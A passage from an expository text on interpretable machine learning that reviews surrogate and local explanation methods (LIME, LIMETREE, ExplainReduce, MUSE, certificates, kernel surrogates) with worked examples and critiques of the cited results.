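1. **Find the large correlations.** Go through the features one at a time, splitting the possible subsets into those that contain the feature and those that don't. Estimate the total squared correlation in each branch by querying the classifier, and drop the branches where it is small. Since the total is 1, only a limited number of branches can survive.
2. **Drop weak features**, those with little share in the correlations that remain.
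3. **Try every set** of up to k of the remaining features and keep the best.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a set whose error is within ε of the lowest possible. For fixed k, ε and number of values per feature, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of features. The proof assumes two classes, independent features that each have finitely many values, and the ability to query the classifier on any input.

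Koriche and Bounia compared their spectral algorithm with a greedy search that adds the most helpful feature at each step. On hidden parities, the spectral algorithm found the best set of features in all 130 runs, while the greedy search found it in only 7 of 120, because no single feature of a parity helps on its own. They also trained small neural networks on nine real datasets with 8 to 20 features, each reduced to a yes-or-no test. The spectral algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy search in 211. But the greedy search's error was never more than 0.018 above the lowest, so these networks behaved very little like parity. The greedy search also took a fraction of a second, while the spectral algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes with five features on the datasets that were timed.

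With three features, there are eight groups, and a reader can make a small surrogate by giving each group the classifier's more common label. The last column, calculated from the error, gives the range for that surrogate's disagreement with the classifier.

| Dataset | Features found | Error | Disagreement of the best surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Clump thickness, cell shape, chromatin | 0.139 | 7.5% to 13.9% |
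| COMPAS | Over 31, more than 2 prior offences, under 25 | 0.138 | 7.5% to 13.8% |
| German credit | No checking account, loan over 18 months, savings under 100 | 0.247 | 14.4% to 24.7% |
| Mushrooms | Odour, gill size, stalk surface | 0.235 | 13.6% to 23.5% |

These figures hold for inputs with independent features. In the COMPAS data, the algorithm treats "over 31" and "under 25" as independent, so some of its inputs describe a person who is both. Disagreement on real defendants could be higher or lower.

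The formal guarantee was also very weak in these experiments. They used an ε of 0.35, and the error can never exceed 0.5. For credit and mushrooms, any three features would have met the guarantee, even useless ones. A smaller ε would require many more queries, because the number of queries grows with 1/ε⁴. That number also roughly quadruples with each extra yes-or-no feature in the set. The good results are evidence that the method works on small problems, but they don't show that the theorem ensures it.

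### Rudin's dilemma and the replies to it

A readable surrogate usually disagrees with the black box on some inputs, so it may not be worth having. Rudin's objection, described earlier, is that a perfect surrogate makes the black box unnecessary, while an imperfect one can't be trusted because the user can't tell which explanations are wrong. Rudin adds that users who distrust the explanation also come to distrust the black box, and that anyone looking for a fault now has two models to troubleshoot.

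The argument against perfect surrogates assumes that the reader can choose which model to run, but an auditor can't. If an auditor found a three-rule surrogate that matched a bank's classifier exactly, the bank could keep using the original, but everybody would know how it makes decisions. The audit would have succeeded, and a regulator would have grounds to demand the simpler model. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping models secret and sees no way around this obstacle except policy.

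An imperfect surrogate can also serve an audit, if the auditor makes claims about the policy and not about individuals. Suppose a surrogate tree contains the rule "decline if repayments exceed a quarter of income". The auditor can run 1,000 such applications through the classifier. If it declines 970, then the bank declines about 97% of these applicants, even if other parts of the tree are wrong. Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. A summary is enough for this kind of audit, but not for an applicant who wants to contest an individual refusal.

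Some people also keep a black box because it predicts better. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that simple models can't adequately capture many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average outcomes, even if it is opaque. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature, a small but real loss in predictive performance. Rudin replies that such comparisons hold the dataset fixed. In the New York electrical grid project, being able to interpret the results led the team to correct the data, which improved performance more than the choice of algorithm did. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* adds that many different models often predict almost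 equally well, so an interpretable one may be among them. Rudin's advice seems right when a developer is free to look for such a model, but it doesn't apply when the search has failed or somebody else owns the classifier.

Wrong explanations do less harm in finding errors than in most other uses, because a developer can test each suspicion on the black box. For example, when a surrogate for a classifier of newsgroup posts gave weight to the word "Posting", a developer could delete the word and see whether the label changed. If it didn't, the developer would have lost only a few minutes. But this test can't catch flaws that the surrogate fails to show, so finding no errors is weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

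The evidence on whether explanations help the people who use them is mixed. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help doctors without reproducing the system's reasoning. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. But the paper also lists studies in which explanations increased people's uncritical reliance on a system, lowered the team's performance, or failed to reveal that a model relied on a spurious pattern. The experiment is enough to refute a blanket rejection of imperfect explanations, because it shows that they can help, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

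In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the classifier could label other inputs. They prove that several common explanations of single decisions are uninformative unless one already knows that the classifier is simple in some way, such as being a shallow tree. They consider this less of a problem for debugging than for legal or safety decisions. That fits the argument above, because a developer can follow a false lead and then discard it, while a court may act on it.

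The remaining reply concerns Rudin's condition that the user can't tell which explanations are wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that an approximation is acceptable if we know where it departs from the model. For a decision that has already been made, we can easily check this by giving the same application to the classifier and the surrogate and comparing the labels. If the labels differ in ten per cent of cases, the surrogate can't explain those cases, but the disagreement doesn't make its other explanations suspect. However, the two models can give the same label for different reasons, so this reply doesn't answer Rudin's example of a surrogate that uses race in place of criminal history.

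To use an explanation on future applications, the user needs to know in advance where it is likely to be wrong. The two-test loan tree, for example, disagreed with the classifier on 80 of 1,000 applications, and 61 of those had repayments between 20% and 25% of income. If 150 applications fall in that band, the tree disagrees with the classifier on 41% of them and on only 2.2% of the rest. The bank could print the tree with the warning "does not apply if repayments are 20% to 25% of income", and readers whose repayments fall outside that band could rely on it far more than the overall agreement of 92% suggests.

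The regions have to match the way people read the explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be faithful on average over a neighbourhood but wrong in the part defined by the features it selects, which is where the user applies it. Each warning also adds conditions to the surrogate. A tree with one excluded band is still easy to read, but if the surrogate and the classifier disagree in hundreds of small, scattered regions, the list of exceptions becomes as hard to read as the classifier.

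## Explaining parts of the input space separately

If the bank only warns that the loan tree does not apply to one band of applicants, those applicants get no explanation. The bank could give them a separate rule. The tree disagreed with the classifier on 80 of 1,000 applications, and 19 of those 80 were outside the band. If the new rule agreed with the classifier on 90% of the 150 applications inside the band, 15 + 19 = 34 disagreements would remain, and overall agreement would rise from 92% to 96.6%. But the bank would have to print the edges of the band and the new rule, and every reader would first have to check whether the tree or the new rule applies.

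Other explanations that divide the input space into regions involve the same trade-off. Each piece can be short and faithful because it describes only one region, but the reader also has to read the list of regions, which grows with the number of pieces. Coverage is the share of inputs to which an explanation applies. The tree with its warning has a coverage of 85%.

### How LIME explains one input

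LIME doesn't list any regions. It fits a weighted sum of a few features around one input x, in the following steps.

1. **Describe x by recognisable parts**, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. The description is a list of ones, one for each part.
2. **Perturb.** Keep a random selection of the parts and remove the rest, by deleting words or greying out patches. Repeat this thousands of times.
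3. **Query** the black box f on every altered version z.
4. **Weight** each version by π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. **Fit.** Select K parts with the lasso, then find their weights by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered versions of the input. Explaining a prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. They acknowledge that describing an input by its parts limits what LIME can express. For example, if a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, a list of image patches cannot convey this.

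To check whether LIME finds the right features, "Why Should I Trust You?" trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any product review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This tests internal fidelity, but only on logistic regressions and decision trees, which are already simple.

They also tested whether the explanations reveal a bad classifier. They trained one to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, but a second look alone seems unlikely to have changed so many answers.

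### The width of the neighbourhood

The choice of σ can reverse an explanation. Suppose a lender's score is f(x) = x³ − 3x, where x is monthly income minus $4,000, in thousands of dollars. The score rises up to an income of $3,000, falls between $3,000 and $5,000, and then rises again. We want to explain the score of an applicant who earns $4,000. If the perturbed incomes are spread evenly over a wide range, LIME's weights form a normal distribution with variance σ²/2. The best-fitting line then has slope 1.5σ² − 3 and a mean squared error of 0.75σ⁶.

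| Width σ | Slope for income | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 48 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 547 | 0.48 |

The applicant would conclude from the first row that more income lowers the score, which is right for a pay rise of $200, and from the last row that more income raises it, which is right for a new job at twice the salary. An explanation is therefore incomplete without its width. R² is a poor guide to the best width here because it rises again in the last two rows while the error keeps growing.

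Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, found the same kind of reversal in a network trained to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. They drew 2,000 points evenly from a disc around one input, labelled them with the network and fitted a logistic regression, then repeated this with smaller discs. With the largest disc, the first feature had a positive weight. With smaller discs, its weight was negative and the fidelity was higher. Neither changed much between the two smallest discs.

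They treat coverage, the size of the region a surrogate explains, as a third quantity to trade against fidelity and complexity. Shrinking the disc that a surrogate tree had to explain raised its fidelity when they limited the tree's depth, and made the tree smaller when they didn't. A lasso surrogate on data from diabetes patients also became more accurate and had fewer non-zero weights as the radius shrank. Since a tiny region makes any surrogate look good, they prefer the surrogate with the larger region when fidelity and complexity are equal.

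However, they measure coverage by the radius of the region, which can be a poor guide to the share of inputs inside it. With ten features, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 1,024, but the larger region may still contain hardly any real applicants. A bank would have to count the customers inside the region to state how many the explanation covers.

The right radius depends on the question, so Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest fitting surrogates over a range of radii. They refitted the half-moon surrogate 500 times at each radius, using 200 new points each time, and plotted the average weights and their spread. Such a plot shows at which radii a weight is stable and where it changes sign.

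### Trees in place of weighted sums

One can also fit a more flexible function inside the neighbourhood instead of shrinking it. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) compared LIME's usual weighted sum, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree as local surrogates for neural networks with four hidden layers. A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree but replaces each yes-or-no test with a gradual transition, so that gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once. The table gives each surrogate's R² against the network on perturbed inputs for five of their eight datasets.

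| Dataset | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 | **0.86** |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | **0.58** |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | **0.96** |
| Diabetes progression | 0.89 | 0.56 | **0.92** |
| Ames house prices | **0.87** | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree did best on seven of the eight datasets. Ordinary trees did worse than weighted sums on two, so the flexibility of sharp steps doesn't always help.

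Bouyahia and Kalogeratos then added hidden layers to the networks. They report that the R² of ordinary trees levelled off or declined after two or three layers, while neural trees kept a much higher R². They also report that the R² of the weighted sum often fell below 0.2 once a network had three or more hidden layers. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the networks had four hidden layers and the weighted sum scored above 0.2 on all eight datasets. A network with more layers can compute a more complicated function but doesn't always, so the number of layers alone doesn't determine whether a weighted sum will work.

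The neural tree also trades some understandability for fidelity. Its tests have the form tanh(x − t), where t is the threshold. An input 0.5 above the threshold gets 0.46, where a sharp test would give 1. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a reader can still follow a path from root to leaf. However, every leaf contributes to the output, so the path alone doesn't determine it. The neural tree's explanations were also less repeatable on the digits. Across repeated runs, the average cosine similarity between the lists of feature weights was 0.82 for the neural tree and 0.98 for the weighted sum.

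Sokol and Flach (2025), in *LIMETREE*, keep sharp tests and use a tree to explain several classes at once. LIME needs a separate weighted sum for each class, and a reader has to combine them. In one photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, a network gave "tennis ball" a probability of 99.3% and "golden retriever" 0.7%. With the ball hidden, "golden retriever" rose to 97%. One LIMETREE tree can represent both facts, because each leaf holds a probability for every class of interest. The tree grows until the loss

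Σ π(z)·½ Σ_c (f_c(z) − g_c(z))² / Σ π(z)

falls below a limit set by the user, where c runs over the classes. Its complexity is its depth divided by the number of patches or, alternatively, its share of the largest possible number of leaves.

For images and text, the tree can be exact in a restricted sense. A picture with eight patches has 2⁸ = 256 versions with patches hidden or visible, and a tree with 256 leaves can store the network's output for each. A smaller tree can instead store, at each leaf, the network's probabilities for the least altered version that reaches it. Any change the smaller tree indicates, such as hiding the ball to change the label to golden retriever, is then correct for that version. Neither guarantee extends to a different photograph.

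Sokol and Flach report that LIMETREE was more faithful than LIME at two thirds of its complexity. This comparison favors trees because it measures a tree's complexity by its depth and LIME's by its number of weights. With nine patches, LIME has nine weights, while a tree of depth six can have 63 tests. In a pilot study, eight people answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMETREE, but all of them rated LIME easy to use and LIMETREE difficult. Six of the eight had a background in machine learning, so people without one would probably find the trees even harder.

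### When a local explanation can be shorter

Rao proves that, at any given length, the best local explanation has a worst-case error no higher than that of the best global one, because every global surrogate is also a candidate in each neighbourhood. Rao also claims a stronger theorem, that for an L-Lipschitz score and a ball of radius r, a local explanation with error at most δ needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits. The number of bits a global explanation needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

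The proof works for small balls. If r is at most δ/L, the score can't change by more than δ between the centre and any other point of the ball, so the constant f(x₀) is accurate enough, and storing one number takes few bits. For larger balls, Rao divides the ball into many small ones and uses a constant in each, but doesn't count the bits needed to store them all. The result can't be right for large balls. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 1.6 around the centre contains the whole input space. For L = 1 and δ = 0.1, the theorem would then imply that a few bits are enough, up to a constant factor, but most of the bumpy functions described earlier need about a million.

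If we count the constants, the length grows roughly as (Lr/δ)^d for d inputs. Halving the radius divides the length by 2^d, or 1,024 for ten inputs, which helps anyone who wants one decision explained. But covering the original ball takes at least 1,024 of the smaller ones, so explaining all of it in pieces doesn't shorten the total in general. The small balls for which Rao's proof works also have uninformative explanations, such as "The score here is about 0.7", which is accurate but doesn't mention any feature.

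### A few local models in place of hundreds

In practice the total can be much shorter than one explanation per input, because neighbouring inputs often have nearly the same explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used this similarity to choose which LIME explanations to show a person with limited time. Their "submodular pick" method scores each feature's importance by its weights in all the explanations, then selects the explanations that together mention the most important features. The selected explanations cover features rather than inputs, and a reader still doesn't know which one to use for a new case.

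ExplainReduce, the method of Seppäläinen and colleagues, selects local models for how well they predict. It starts with a large set of them, usually 500, made by LIME or a similar method. Each is a function that can be applied to any input, not just the one it was fitted to. Let S be the set of k models to keep. The method can maximise

coverage(S) = share of inputs on which some model in S has a loss of at most ε,

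or minimise

loss(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ (lowest loss on xⱼ of any model in S),

or maximise an equally weighted average of the coverage and the proportional reduction in loss. The average gave the best balance in their experiments.

Finding the best set of models is computationally hard, so ExplainReduce uses a greedy method that adds whichever model helps most at each step. Suppose there are six equal groups of applicants and we want two models. Model A fits groups 2 to 5, B fits groups 1 to 3 and C fits groups 4 to 6. The greedy method picks A first and covers only five groups, while B and C together would cover all six. For coverage, the greedy method always reaches at least 75% of the best possible value with two models and 67% with five. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that it usually came much closer to the best value.

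The tests covered twelve datasets, six for classification and six for regression, with between 2,059 and 266,421 rows. The black boxes included random forests, neural networks and boosted ensembles. On many of the datasets, five models matched the black box on new inputs about as well as all 500 did, and sometimes better. Using more than five brought little improvement. For a random forest that separates quark jets from gluon jets, four logistic regressions were enough to show patterns physicists expect, such as wider jets being more gluon-like.

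The selection criteria can be misleading, however, because they let each input use whichever model fits it best. For any classifier with two classes, such as approving or declining applicants, one could keep two "models", one that always approves and one that always declines. For each applicant, one of them matches the classifier, so coverage is 100% and the loss is zero. But the pair explains nothing, because one can't know which model to use without running the classifier.

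For this reason, the results on new inputs matter most. The single linear model described earlier, which beat the local models on new Adult census records, covers only about 60% of the records, fewer than the local sets do. The local sets probably contain a suitable model for most people, but choosing the one assigned to the nearest training record often gives the wrong model. A reader also needs the training data to find the nearest neighbour. The map that assigns people to the five weighted sums is too large for one page, although the sums themselves fit on one. Seppäläinen and colleagues name a related limitation, that the method ignores whether the inputs sharing a model lie close together.

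### Regions that a reader can check

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, object that LIME doesn't specify where each of its local models applies. Their method, MUSE, specifies the regions explicitly, using two levels of rules. An outer rule defines a group, such as people who smoke and don't exercise, and inner rules describe how the classifier labels people in that group. The user can choose the features that define the groups, so a doctor interested in smoking and exercise can get an explanation organised around them.

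MUSE maximises a weighted sum of five terms, which reward

- few conditions in total
- few features that appear in both outer and inner rules
- few inputs that satisfy more than one rule
- many inputs that satisfy at least one rule
- few disagreements with the black box

In the experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues also allowed at most 20 rules, five groups, and seven conditions per outer or inner clause. The fourth term is coverage in the sense used here, and it was between 95% and 98%. Inputs that match no rule get the label that the classifier most often gives such inputs.

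Lakkaraju and colleagues used MUSE to explain a five-layer neural network that predicts depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. MUSE matched the network for about 80% of these people with an average of ten conditions per rule, which is still long, but the other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. They also gave each of 33 people one of three explanations and asked five questions about how the model would label certain patients. Another 11 people answered the questions using rules organised around the features in the question.

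| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| Interpretable decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| MUSE, organised around the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

If the 33 people were split evenly, each group gave 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over the decision set is about three answers. The differences in time are larger and more convincing. The explanation determined the correct answers, so the study measured whether people could read the rules, not whether they could predict the network. Lakkaraju and colleagues planned the same test for LIME but dropped it because people in early discussions found such questions almost impossible to answer without knowing where each local model applied.

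Each explanation can also include the region where it applies. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) explains the classifier's decision on an input x by a "certificate", a small set of features such that a random input y with the same values as x on those features gets a different label with probability at most ε. An applicant who reads "declined because of a past default and no savings" can tell that the explanation also applies to everyone else with a past default and no savings.

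When features are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, a certificate of three features covers 12.5% of inputs and one of ten features covers 0.1%. A short certificate is therefore easier to read and applies to more inputs, but it is less precise. Blanc and colleagues note that one feature may be enough for an error of 1% even when a certificate with no error would need every feature.

Their certificates are also all paths through a single decision tree that approximates the classifier across the whole input space. The tree may be too large to build, since a tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, but the algorithm computes only the 30 tests on the path it needs. An auditor can also ask for the first few levels of the tree to get a rough picture of the whole policy. The guarantees hold only for most inputs and assume the same independent, evenly balanced features.

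### Gaussian terms as separate pieces

A kernel surrogate with several Gaussian terms can also describe the input space region by region, with the points z₁, …, zₘ as the centres. Near z₁, we can ignore the other terms and read the surrogate as "approve applicants who resemble z₁" only if the points are far enough apart relative to the kernel's width.

Let D be the smallest distance between any two points and B the largest weight in absolute value. Assign each input x to its nearest point. Every other point is then at least D/2 from x, because otherwise that point and the nearest one would be less than D apart. With the kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/c), each of the other m − 1 terms is therefore at most B·exp(−D²/(4c)) in size. Together they change the score by at most τ if

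D ≥ 2·√(c·ln((m − 1)B/τ)).

When this holds, the nearest term and the constant b alone determine the label of x, except where their score is within τ of zero. The absolute value of b must be larger than τ, because otherwise the sum of the distant terms could determine the label of inputs far from every point.

With five points of weight 1, c = 2, b = −0.5 and τ = 0.01, the condition requires the points to be at least 6.9 apart. With any one point alone, the surrogate approves inputs within 1.18 of that point, and adding the other four can move that boundary only to between 1.16 and 1.19. The whole surrogate then amounts to the rule "approve anyone within about 1.2 of one of these five applicants". Each point determines its region, so the regions need no separate description.

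Even when the balls are separate, the surrogate can approve an input that lies outside all of them. For example, suppose two points of weight 1 are at −1 and 1, with c = 2 and b = −0.8. With either point alone, the surrogate would approve only inputs within 0.67 of that point, which excludes 0. But at 0 the two terms add up to 1.21, which is more than 0.8, so the surrogate approves it. Someone who read the two points as separate pieces would predict the wrong label there.

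The few-point classifiers of Huusari and colleagues fail this condition by a wide margin. Huusari and colleagues set c to twice the square of the mean distance between training inputs. To meet the condition, five points with weights near 1 would have to lie almost seven times that distance apart, which is impossible if they resemble real inputs. The points therefore work only in combination, and a reader has to consider all five for every input.

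With a narrower kernel, the regions can again be read separately, but they are smaller. If the five points lie one mean distance apart and b is again minus half the weight, the condition limits each ball to a radius of about 0.17 times the mean distance. In data with many features, hardly any inputs lie that close to a given point, so the surrogate would give almost every input the default label. Reading the regions separately suits a classifier that accepts a few tight, well-separated clusters, such as standard part shapes on a production line, but not one for loan applicants, who are spread too evenly.
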